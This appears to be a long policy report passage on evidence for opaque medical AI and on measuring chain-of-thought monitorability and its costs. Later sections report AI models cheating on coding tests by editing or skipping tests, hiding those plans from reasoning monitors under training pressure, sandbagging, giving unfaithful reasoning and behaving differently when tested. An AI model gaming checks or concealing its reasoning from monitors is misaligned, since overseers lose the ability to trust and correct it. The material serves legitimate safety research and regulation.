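Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer's plan describes the changes it intends to make to a device, how it will develop and test them, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes the plan covers without a new submission for each one. According to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), the guidance also sets out when a modification still needs a new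 submission.

A hypothetical company plans to retrain its brain-scan software for two new types of scanner. Under the plan, the new version must find at least 90% of bleeds and leave unflagged at least 85% of scans without bleeds, in a test on 2,000 scans kept out of training. If it falls short on either measure, the company keeps the old version. The plan also requires separate results for the old scanners, in case the update improves performance on the new scanners but worsens it on the old ones. It does not require anyone to know why the retrained network judges a particular scan differently.

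Such a plan can catch only the failures its tests measure. If the company tries many versions on the same 2,000 scans, one may also pass by luck. For example, if 20 inadequate versions each have an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A sound plan would limit the number of attempts or require fresh scans.

Surveillance after a device enters use can catch problems that earlier tests missed. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's mammography system on 115,973 past mammograms from British screening services. The system found 54.1% of cancers, including those discovered only later, while the first human reader found 43.7%. The researchers then ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect patients' care. The new data differed enough from the old that they had to reset the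 threshold at which the system flagged a mammogram. They could detect and correct this problem by comparing results, without an explanation of how the network worked.

### A mammography trial and a sepsis alarm

A randomised trial can justify an opaque system more directly. In Sweden, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by two radiologists, the usual practice. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* identifies the AI, Transpara, as a convolutional neural network, a type of image model whose decision rule people cannot read. Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists interpret the images.

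According to *Augmentation or erosion*, screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without among the first 80,033 women, a difference just short of statistical significance. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. In later results, the detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without, and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

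Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm, so the researchers also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a 12% reduction. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the trial did not show that AI prevents interval cancers. It did rule out an increase above the researchers' preset limit of 20%. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was the same.

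These results are a strong reason to use this system in a similar screening programme, where a readable scorecard that found fewer cancers would be hard to defend. They do not show that the system reduces deaths, and they come from one country, one AI system and fairly experienced radiologists. They also depend on the radiologists, since the AI never made the final decision alone.

The Epic sepsis model shows what can happen without such evidence. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sold hospitals a program that warned staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it, although the FDA had not reviewed it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on the records of 38,455 hospital stays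 at the University of Michigan.

Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. At the alert threshold used in the study, the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, about one in eight of which involved sepsis. It caught only 183 patients with sepsis whom staff had not treated promptly with antibiotics. Its AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents.

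Epic responded that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. A hospital can do this by changing the alert threshold, but that only trades missed cases against false alarms and does not change the AUC. Retraining the model on local patients might have helped more. The study covered one health system, so the model may have worked better elsewhere, but hospitals could not assume that it did.

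Unlike Transpara, Epic's sepsis model was opaque only because it was proprietary. Wong and colleagues describe it as a form of logistic regression, so if Epic had published the weights, anyone could have read them and looked for suspicious ones. But the researchers who found that the model missed two-thirds of cases did so by comparing its alerts with what happened to patients. Under the FDA's current guidance, software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm is a device, so a manufacturer could not use the exemption.

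### Whether doctors need explanations

The philosopher Alex John London defends the use of opaque systems in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). He argues that medicine's knowledge of causes is often incomplete, so verifying that a treatment works can matter more than explaining why. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it relieves pain, for example, because they could see that it worked. Insisting on explainable software could deny patients a more accurate diagnosis.

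A convincing explanation can also be wrong. Doctors once gave heart attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, reasoning that these often precede sudden death. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt et al., 1991) reported a randomised trial of two such drugs, in which 63 of the 755 patients taking them had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, so a regulator that accepted the explanation instead of a trial would have approved a treatment that increased deaths.

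London wants regulators to confine each system to tasks on which someone has verified its accuracy. His argument therefore supports Transpara well, but it gives little support to a device whose manufacturer has so far only compared it with an older product on past scans.

Other critics object to the explanations themselves. In *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues argue that post hoc explanations give doctors a false sense of understanding. Two patients with nearly identical records might get the same prediction but quite different explanations. Babic and colleagues want regulators to focus on how safely and effectively a device performs when its intended users operate it, using clinical trials if necessary.

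*The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion about individual patients. A heat map on a chest X-ray may highlight part of a lung without showing whether the model responded to signs of infection or to the outline of the heart. The doctor has to guess which, and may assume the model noticed what a doctor would have. The paper recommends thorough testing, including at other hospitals, but says explanations can help developers look for faults across a whole model.

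*The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2024) responds to the case for accuracy by arguing that patients benefit from a model only through what doctors do with its output. If doctors ignore an accurate black box or misunderstand its predictions, a less accurate model that they can interpret may lead to better care. This is a good reason not to judge a device by its AUC alone, but it does not show that interpretable models lead to better care in practice. A trial could show which version of a particular device is better by comparing how patients fare when their doctors use each one, as the Swedish trial did for screening with and without AI.

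Another reply, from Rudin's work, is that a hospital may not need a black box for tables of patient data. Reading an interpretable model can also reveal faults that ordinary testing misses, as it did with the asthma rule in the pneumonia data. Advocates of testing can answer that a randomised trial would also have exposed that rule, but it would have done so only after the model had sent patients with asthma home and they had become seriously ill.

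This evidence supports requiring performance tests for every important use, and also a readable model where one is good enough. None of it supports requiring post hoc explanations of opaque devices. By this standard the decision-support exemption is too generous, because it can reward a developer for supplying an explanation whose accuracy nobody has tested.

### Devices built on language models

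The FDA is considering how to review devices that use generative AI, such as chatbots that assess symptoms. These devices accept open-ended questions, and their answers can vary. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, asks for advice and does not change policy. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the paper received more than 500 comments. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

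The paper proposes judging risk by how independently a system acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that patient-facing systems may carry more risk because patients are less able to tell whether an answer is reliable. The exemption for software that doctors can review reflects the same concern.

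The FDA's approach to testing borrows from how medicine assesses doctors, who qualify without being tested on every case they might meet. Developers would first run benchmark tests of a device's knowledge and safety. They might then test it on real patient data, or in "shadow deployment", where it runs alongside normal care without affecting it. Some devices would need a prospective study. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), tests for agents would check whether they pause for human approval before taking irreversible actions.

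The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which sells regulatory and engineering services to device makers and has lobbied for this change, argues that monitoring catches failures no earlier study could predict. Under the expected-loss model, that trade is worthwhile only if monitoring would reveal the failures in time and the manufacturer could withdraw the device. Lenz (2026) adds in *Regulating a Moving Target* that FDA guidance already allows a version of this trade, but that the agency has been reluctant to use it.

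Developers can also limit how much of a device needs this treatment. In December 2025 the FDA cleared a product from UpDoc that, according to Innolitics, uses a language model for conversation and a fixed protocol for clinical decisions. Reviewers can read the whole protocol, but they still have to test whether it gets the right information from the conversation. A lender that used a language model only to read payslips would divide the work in a similar way.

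### Why trials are harder to apply to general agents

The Swedish trial tested one version of one product on one task. Researchers began recruiting in 2021 and published the full results in 2026. The trial used Transpara 1.7, and *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. With version 2.1, more of those cancers would go to two radiologists under the trial's rules. This is probably an improvement, but the trial did not test it. A company that sells an agent may replace the underlying model several times a year, and customers may change its instructions and tools in between.

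An agent's work is also much more varied. Every woman in the trial had the same kind of examination, so the average result was a useful guide to the next examination. An agent might both answer emails and change a hospital's computer systems, and a trial made up mostly of emails would provide little evidence about the more dangerous work. Researchers could run a separate trial for each use, as London's condition requires, but a general agent's customers will keep finding new uses.

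Comparing rates of rare failures requires very large trials. Suppose one agent causes serious harm in 1 task in 10,000 and another in 1 in 20,000. Researchers would need about 470,000 tasks for each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Agents work fast enough to make this possible for some jobs, but finding out which tasks went wrong is harder.

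In the mammography trial, a missed cancer usually came to light when the woman developed symptoms, whether or not the AI had flagged anything. An agent's mistake may stay hidden unless a monitor flags it. Suppose a monitor catches 60% of one agent's 15 failures in 100,000 tasks and 90% of another agent's 10 failures in the same number of tasks. It will flag nine failures by each, so a trial that counted only flagged failures would make the agents look equally safe. Researchers can compare agents fairly only if they have another way to find failures or know what share the monitor misses.

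Randomisation also does not solve the problem of a system that behaves differently under test. Transpara's network calculates a score from the image and has no information about whether the woman is in a trial. But a language model may find clues in its instructions or surroundings that it is being tested. If both agents in a trial behave unusually well for that reason, the comparison will be fair but will not predict what happens afterwards.

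A company could reduce this problem by randomly assigning real tasks to two agents during ordinary work, so that nothing distinguishes the trial from normal use. Shadow deployment is less suitable for agents than for software that reads scans. If an agent orders a blood test in shadow mode, nobody takes the blood, so the agent never gets the result it needs for its next step. A live trial avoids this, but it exposes people to the harm it is meant to measure. It would also miss an agent that misbehaves only when it gets an unusual opportunity, such as access to its own monitoring system. To catch that, someone must be able to recognise the misbehaviour from the agent's reasoning or actions the first time it happens.

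## How chain-of-thought monitorability is measured

To measure monitorability, researchers set up situations in which they know what a monitor should find, then count how often it finds it. A developer that waits for an agent to misbehave in real use may learn too late that its monitor cannot recognise the misbehaviour. The results depend heavily on how researchers design the test and who judges the answers, which is a problem for any rule that sets a minimum score.

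### Planting a hint

In most faithfulness tests, researchers plant a hint in the prompt. Suppose a model picks A on a multiple-choice question. The researchers ask again, adding that a professor thinks the answer is C, and the model switches to C. The hint probably caused the switch, so the reasoning counts as faithful only if it mentions the hint.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a well-known version of this test in 2025, using six types of hint. According to *Lie to Me*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning was longer than faithful reasoning, so greater length did not indicate that reasoning was faithful. When reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases.

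Both models are now old, but *Lie to Me* repeated the test in early 2026 on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training method than on its size.

Young (2026) showed in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* that these rates also depend on how the reasoning is judged. Young took the 10,276 cases from *Lie to Me* in which a hint had changed the answer and classified the reasoning in three ways. The first method searched for phrases such as "the professor suggested". The second added a panel of three language models to judge the cases in which the search found nothing. The third asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer. The table shows the share of reasoning that each method classed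 as faithful.

| Model | Phrase search | Search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 94.4% | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| All 12 models | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 by the second method and seventh by the third, while OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth to third. The two methods' results differ most for hints like the professor's, which exploit a model's tendency to agree with people. A model might write that the professor suggested C, then argue for C on other grounds. The search counts this as faithful, but Sonnet does so only if the suggestion was a reason for the answer. For such hints, the second method classed 97.3% of the reasoning as faithful, and Sonnet classed 53.9%. A monitor may not need the stricter standard,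 since the mention alone could prompt a flag.

Hints mainly reveal one kind of unfaithfulness, in which the model justifies an answer it had already reached. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe two others, and no single test detects all three. The text may give the model room to compute without reflecting what it computes, which researchers test by altering the text and checking whether performance falls as expected. The model may also encode information in its exact wording, in which case paraphrasing the text should lower its performance.

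Researchers can also look for unfaithfulness without planting anything in the prompt. One sign is that a model answers yes to both "Is river A longer than river B?" and "Is river B longer than river A?", giving a different argument each time. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that reasoning models were generally more faithful than other models, but not entirely faithful.

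### Why incomplete reasoning can still be useful

A monitor can often fill in what a chain of thought leaves out. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that skips 2 × 2 = 4 while writing out a long multiplication. Its text is not fully faithful, but a monitor that can do the missing step can still follow it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that hint tests are too strict because they assume that a model's internal computation can be read out cleanly as a step-by-step account.

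Omissions from a chain of thought matter most when they conceal misbehaviour. Korbak and colleagues argued that a model can leave out less when it cannot do the task without writing out its reasoning. Early experiments supported this, with perfect or nearly perfect monitoring when the reasoning was necessary. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) reports exceptions.

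In one study, researchers gave small open-weight models hard classification problems, such as diagnosing thyroid conditions from 22 facts about a patient. They looked at cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of answering correctly without reasoning first. Then they removed one fact from the prompt and measured how much less often the model was right. For Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers, and a field about the hormone thyroxine influenced at least 24%. The chains of thought almost never listed either as a factor.

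Bürger and colleagues also inserted the missing fact only after the model had reached an answer. This produced 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field. Both facts had therefore influenced the answer mostly through the written reasoning, perhaps by slightly biasing many steps, although neither appeared there as a reason.

Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work when the misbehaviour itself takes many consecutive steps of reasoning. A coding agent may have to write a lot to understand a hard task, yet need no extra writing to decide to hard-code the answers its tests expect. An elaborate cheat would be harder to plan without writing about it. If they are right, the difficulty of a task is little reason to trust monitoring when the misbehaviour is easy. The evidence comes from models with at most 31 billion parameters, and using a patient's sex in a diagnosis is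 not misconduct, so the failure rates may not carry over to frontier agents.

### OpenAI's three kinds of test

OpenAI introduced a broader set of tests in *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025). It comprises 13 evaluations across 24 environments, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), and they are of three kinds:

- Intervention tests change the model's input, for example by adding a hint, and ask whether a monitor can tell that the change affected the answer.
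- Process tests ask how the model reached its answer, such as whether it used a particular theorem in a maths problem.
- Outcome-property tests ask whether the model's output has some property, such as cheating on a coding task.

OpenAI has published results on the full set for o3, GPT-5 Thinking, GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Thinking. For o1, it has published results only on the part that needs no tools.

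The metric is called g-mean². In its simplest form it is

g-mean² = recall × specificity

If a monitor flags 80 of 100 runs in which a model cheated (a recall of 0.8) and leaves 90 of 100 honest runs unflagged (a specificity of 0.9), its score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every run or no runs scores 0.

A monitor with 90% recall and 80% specificity has the same product of recall and specificity, 0.72, as one with 80% recall and 90% specificity. The first monitor would miss half as many cases but raise twice as many false alarms, so a regulator cannot choose between them from the product alone.

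Intervention tests need a longer calculation, because a model sometimes gives the hinted answer by chance. Suppose it does so in 60 of 100 runs with the hint and 20 of 100 without. The hint then accounts for at least 40 of the 60, a quantity that epidemiologists call the excess fraction. If the monitor flags 30 of the 60, it gets credit for a recall of 30/40, or 75%. In general, if the model gives the hinted answer at rate p₁ with the hint and p₀ without it, and the monitor flags a share q of the hinted answers in the runs with the hint,

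credited recall = min(1, q × p₁ / (p₁ − p₀))

The full formula in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) multiplies this by the geometric mean of two specificities, one for runs without the hint and one for runs in which the model was given the hint but did not follow it. If this value is 0.75 and the specificities are 100% and 81%, their geometric mean is 90% and the score is 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675.

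*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) shows that the credited recall is only an upper limit on true recall. Even if the hint caused exactly 40 answers, as many as 20 of the monitor's 30 flags may have been on the other 20 answers, in which case the monitor caught only 10 of the 40. True recall could be anywhere between 25% and 75%, and more runs would not narrow the range. Testers can avoid this by hinting at an answer the model would otherwise never give, because every hinted answer then comes from the hint.

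### When the test is at fault

OpenAI runs each question 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without it. Even if the intervention does nothing, about half the questions will seem to show an effect by chance, and the monitor will appear to have missed a real effect.

Guan and colleagues tested monitorability on sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose, and it seemed to fall late in a training run. This result was misleading because the model was not sandbagging on many of the questions they scored. They now use 60% of the runs to pick out questions with a real effect and calculate the score from the other 40%. Too few questions qualified in the later part of training for them to report a score there.

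The GPT-5.4 card describes another fault in the tests. The model scored well below GPT-5 Thinking on two groups of tests, Memory and Anti-Scheming. OpenAI's staff read a sample of the Memory runs that had been counted as false alarms by the monitor. In many of them the reasoning did use the hint, but a separate grader had judged that the hint did not affect the final answer. OpenAI could not rule out that the model had overstated its use of the hint. It planned to drop both groups from future system cards until it had fixed them.

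### Reading the reasoning or watching the actions

OpenAI also varies whether the monitor, GPT-5 Thinking, sees only the chain of thought, only the actions and final outputs, or everything. In the GPT-5.4 results, monitors that could read the chain of thought did substantially better than those limited to actions. Scores generally rose as the reasoning got longer, so a developer might accept a smaller model that writes longer reasoning.

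Other tests found similar results. *Value Leakage* (2026), which examines how a model's own values bias its answers, reports much lower scores for every model when the monitor saw only the reply to the user. In *Lie to Me*, a keyword search found acknowledgements of hints in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers.

How much a monitor gains from reading the chain of thought depends on the misbehaviour. A command that deletes a database appears in the log of actions, so a monitor may not need the reasoning to catch it, but a deliberately wrong answer looks like an honest mistake unless the reasoning reveals the intent.

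The reasoning may not reveal a subtle influence either. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) compared implicit nudges to a model with explicit instructions to act on them. In three of the settings, monitors' detection rates were 46, 11 and 42 percentage points higher with explicit instructions. A test that relies on explicit instructions could therefore make a monitor look much better than it is at catching biases that the model was not told to act on.

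Davies and Bearman call the benefit of reading the reasoning "uplift". Of the five indicators they looked for, it is the only one that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all report in full, though the companies use different tasks and metrics. A fall in uplift could mean that the reasoning has become less informative or that monitors have become better at judging actions.

### Legibility and coverage scores

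The method of Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind takes less work, because it needs no planted hint or misbehaviour. A language model scores each chain of thought from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage. If the question asks for the longest side of a right triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4, reasoning that only takes the square root of 25 gets 4 for legibility but 2 for coverage, because it does not show where the 25 came from.

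Emmons and colleagues score only correct answers to hard problems, because the chain of thought might be a rationalisation when the problem is easy, and the reasoning might just be confused when the answer is wrong. To check the grader, they damaged good reasoning by rewriting it in an invented language or deleting steps, and the relevant scores fell. They then graded five models, once with Gemini 2.5 Pro and once with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table gives percentages of the maximum score.

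| Model | Legibility (Pro) | Legibility (Flash) | Coverage (Pro) | Coverage (Flash) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9 | 99.9 | 97.9 | 98.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7 | 99.6 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2 | 97.8 | 98.1 | 97.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3 | 93.6 | 95.3 | 94.0 |

Scores this close to the maximum are of little use for choosing between models. Changing the grader moved Qwen3's legibility score by 3.7 points, more than the gap between any two models under the first grader. The scores would be more useful for detecting a large drop, such as a later model scoring 60%.

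High coverage also does not rule out a hidden influence. DeepSeek-R1 scored about 98% for coverage but had acknowledged only 39% of hints in Anthropic's test, which used different tasks and measured something different. Reasoning can include every step needed to justify an answer while omitting the hint that prompted it, such as a professor's suggestion.

### What the tests miss

Emmons and colleagues measure how a model reasons by default, and warn that their scores do not cover a model that is trying to evade a monitor. Testers can study evasion by telling a model to hide its reasoning. OpenAI relied largely on tests of this kind when it found that GPT-6 Astra could evade its monitors.

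OpenAI also measures CoT controllability with more than 13,000 tasks that tell a model to change how it reasons, such as by avoiding certain words or writing only in lower case. GPT-5.4 Thinking followed these instructions in 0.3% of chains of thought 10,000 characters long. A low rate is reassuring, although a model may find it easier to leave out one incriminating sentence than to write 10,000 characters in lower case. A model that scores high can shape its reasoning but might not do so unprompted.

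Rare failures are hard to test because testers have few examples. Guan and colleagues report a process or outcome score if it rests on at least three positive cases. A monitor that catches only half of such cases would catch all three one time in eight. To show with 95% confidence that recall is above 90%, a tester would need 29 cases with no misses. The result would still apply only to the kinds of misbehaviour the testers had thought to include.

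The monitor's ability affects every score. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) distinguishes between what an ideal monitor could infer from a chain of thought and what a real monitor with limited capacity does infer. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) treats monitorability as a property of the model alone, but its scores come from particular monitors, mainly Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

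### Whether a rule could rely on these scores

Suppose a rule required a model to acknowledge at least 80% of the hints that change its answers. On Young's figures, seven of the 12 models would pass with the phrase search and panel as judge, three would pass with Claude Sonnet 4, and only two would pass under both methods. Whether a model met a fixed minimum on hint tests would therefore depend largely on the choice of judge.

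A fixed minimum for g-mean² is not much safer. OpenAI changed its method of selecting questions within months and then set two groups of tests aside. Davies and Bearman found no standard benchmark or set-up for comparing detection between developers. They propose what developers should report without naming particular tests, partly to allow for better methods and partly to make the scores harder to game. However, developers could then choose tests that make their results look better.

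The scores are more useful for comparing two systems. An evaluator can give both systems the same tasks, monitor and grader so that some errors cancel out, though the changes in ranking that Young reports show that others will not. A rule could therefore require the supposedly more monitorable system to score higher under at least two methods of judging, and otherwise treat the comparison as undecided.

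Recall and false-alarm rates on planted misbehaviour are the best candidates for a deployment rule, especially when a program can check what happened. For example, a program can check whether an agent edited a test file without relying on a grader's opinion. The evaluator would need new cases each time, because OpenAI has released most of its test data and a developer could train on it. The evaluator should also use the monitor that will run in deployment, with the same access to the reasoning, or the measured recall may not apply to deployment.

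## What monitorability costs in model size, reasoning length and training

Choosing a system that a fair test has shown to be easier to monitor usually means giving something up. Researchers at OpenAI have used the phrase "monitorability tax" for two different sacrifices, either of which a developer can make without the other. The first comes in training, when the developer stops rewarding or penalising what a model writes in its chain of thought, even though such pressure might produce a better model. The second comes in use, when the operator runs a smaller model that reasons for longer instead of a larger one that reasons briefly.

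### Penalising a model for planning to cheat

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) describes how OpenAI monitored its then most advanced model during training. The model had to add features to software so that all the tests passed. It found two ways to cheat that worked in nearly every training environment. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the testing framework skip them.

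A simple text search could find both cheats in hindsight, so the researchers could count how many a monitor had caught. The monitor, a weaker model called GPT-4o, caught 95% when it read the chain of thought as well as the actions, and 60% when it saw only actions and outputs. For the early exit alone, reading the chain of thought raised recall from 40% to 93%.

A developer with such a good monitor might want to use it in training to penalise the model whenever it plans to cheat. Baker and colleagues tried this on a less advanced model. They made it possible for the model to edit the tests, although its instructions said not to, and counted a solution as cheating if it passed the edited tests but failed the originals. One version earned its reward just by passing the tests. The other also had to avoid triggering a GPT-4o monitor that read only its chain of thought.

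Both versions learned to cheat. The first wrote its plans openly, and by halfway through training the monitor caught almost every case. The second cheated less and produced more genuine solutions, but the monitor's recall fell to nearly zero. In a typical case, the second version wrote about which files to look at and what to double-check, then edited a test to make it always pass.

An invented example shows how one penalty can have both effects. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a task. Ten are genuine solutions, 30 are cheats that it announces in its reasoning, and five are cheats that it does not mention. Without the penalty, training reinforces all 45. With the penalty, the 30 announced cheats get no reward, so training reinforces only the ten genuine solutions and the five silent cheats, and both become more common. If the task is too hard for the model to solve honestly, only the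 silent cheats are rewarded.

These cheats were simple, and the model could hide them only because the monitor had no access to its actions. Like Bürger and colleagues, Baker and colleagues expect elaborate cheats to be harder to hide, though they also expect models to get better at hiding them.

Leaving the reasoning unpenalised also had drawbacks. Early in training, the penalised model solved more tasks honestly and cheated no more than the unpenalised one. The researchers also used the monitor to filter solutions, which does not teach a model to hide anything. They let each model attempt a task up to 32 times and took the first solution the monitor accepted. From about a quarter of the way through training, the penalised model's accepted solutions contained much more cheating, while the rate for the unpenalised model stayed low. But midway through training, the unpenalised model often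 failed to produce an acceptable solution in 32 attempts. An operator would have paid for 32 unusable attempts, but would have known they were unusable.

In principle, a developer could use the penalty for its early benefit and drop it before the model learned to hide its plans. The researchers could tell when the hiding began because they had set up a cheat that a program could detect. Most training has no such check, so they suggest that developers may have to accept the monitorability tax and avoid putting strong pressure on the chain of thought.

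### Running a smaller model for longer

Baker and colleagues also mentioned slightly weaker models and more expensive inference (the computation needed to run a trained model) as forms the tax could take. OpenAI's December 2025 paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, examined the added inference by comparing models of different sizes at different levels of reasoning effort. It found that a developer could replace a model running at low effort with a smaller one running at higher effort and get a more monitorable system with roughly the same capability, but the smaller model needed more computing power in total.

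A smaller model can use more computation than a larger one if it needs many more tokens to solve the same problem. Producing a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter. Suppose, for illustration, that a model with 32 billion parameters solves a problem in 2,000 tokens and one with 8 billion needs 12,000. The large model uses about 128 trillion operations and the small one about 192 trillion, which is 50% more. Even if the small model generates tokens four times as fast, it takes 50% longer to answer. The small model would use no extra computation if it needed only 8,000 tokens, a third more if it needed about 10,667, and 100% more if it needed 16,000.

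At 16,000 tokens, the small model would use twice as much computing power as the large one. The difference in computing power therefore depends heavily on how many extra tokens the small model needs, which an operator can measure on its own tasks.

The extra financial cost may shrink over time. Epoch AI, a research group, argues that the price of running a model at any given level of capability falls quickly, partly because better training lets small models match earlier large ones. An extra ten cents per task could fall to one cent. However, the larger model would also become cheaper, so the smaller one might still cost 50% more, which would matter to a firm competing on price.

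### Pressure that reaches the reasoning indirectly

A developer can accidentally train on the chain of thought even after deciding not to. OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded chains of thought while training some of its models. It investigated and concluded that this was unlikely to have affected their monitorability much. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly accepts that conclusion. The reviewer judges that OpenAI's evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. A rule against training on reasoning would therefore also need to require developers to check that their training systems comply.

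The harm from such grading probably depends on what the grader rewards. If it rewards reasoning in the user's own language, a model that plans to cheat can still say so in that language. If it penalises any mention of cheating while cheating still earns a reward, the model cannot both describe its plan and collect the full reward.

Training that grades only the final output can also put pressure on a model's reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways this happens. A model that learns to make its outputs look safe may start making its reasoning look safe too. And because the output follows from the reasoning, innocent-looking reasoning may lead to innocent-looking output more often, so rewarding the output also reinforces that reasoning. The paper offers two countermeasures that improve on ordinary training, so developers may be able to avoid some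 of this harm with little sacrifice.

Baker and colleagues describe a subtler pressure from OpenAI's own practice of fixing the bugs behind cheats that the monitor flagged during training. Cheats that the monitor missed kept earning rewards, so over time training could favour cheats that a model doesn't write about. The researchers had seen no evidence of this effect. Leaving bugs unfixed to avoid it would be a large sacrifice.

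Length penalties are harder to give up, because they save money on every task. A developer that rewards correct answers and deducts something for each token encourages the model to leave out any written reasoning it can do without, which can include a decision to cheat. Baker and colleagues worried that length penalties would push more of the reasoning into the model's activations, though they had not yet seen shorter reasoning cause a problem.

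Shortening a model's reasoning does not always make it less monitorable, as the title of *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* states. In Anthropic's hint test, unfaithful reasoning was longer than faithful reasoning, so some of what a length penalty removes may be padding. But one of the models that Bakker and Anwar (2026) set out to repair in *Monitorability Is Trainable* had become less monitorable because its reasoning was compressed. A developer that wants the savings from shorter reasoning should therefore measure recall before and after adding the penalty.

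Reasoning can become misleading even when nobody grades or shortens it. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues trained small models on tasks with a built-in loophole. In one, the model had to solve hard maths problems, but the checker also accepted any negative number. In another, it had to translate a theorem into the proof language Lean, but the checker tested only whether the result compiled, so a trivial statement would pass. The reward depended only on the checker, yet the monitor's accuracy fell sharply on both tasks. The models wrote what looked like real working, including correct steps, and then gave an answer that used the loophole.

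This weakens the idea that a developer can keep reasoning monitorable by leaving it alone. The setting was artificial, though. The models had 7 billion parameters, the maths prompts contained hints about the loophole, and the monitor was another 7-billion-parameter model that saw the reasoning but not the answer. A monitor that saw both could have noticed that the answer differed from the number the reasoning led to.

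### Why findings on controllability changed

If a model could shape its chain of thought at will, it could hide misbehaviour without any training to do so. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported controllability scores for 13 reasoning models. The frontier models followed instructions about their reasoning in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were failing to follow the instruction, but still did not follow it.

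Three of the results bear on the choice between a large model and a smaller one that writes more:

- In two families of open-weight models, larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, although the effect levelled off.
- Models had less control when they reasoned for longer.
- Reinforcement learning on maths reduced control more than tenfold in OLMo-3-7B, a small open-weight model.

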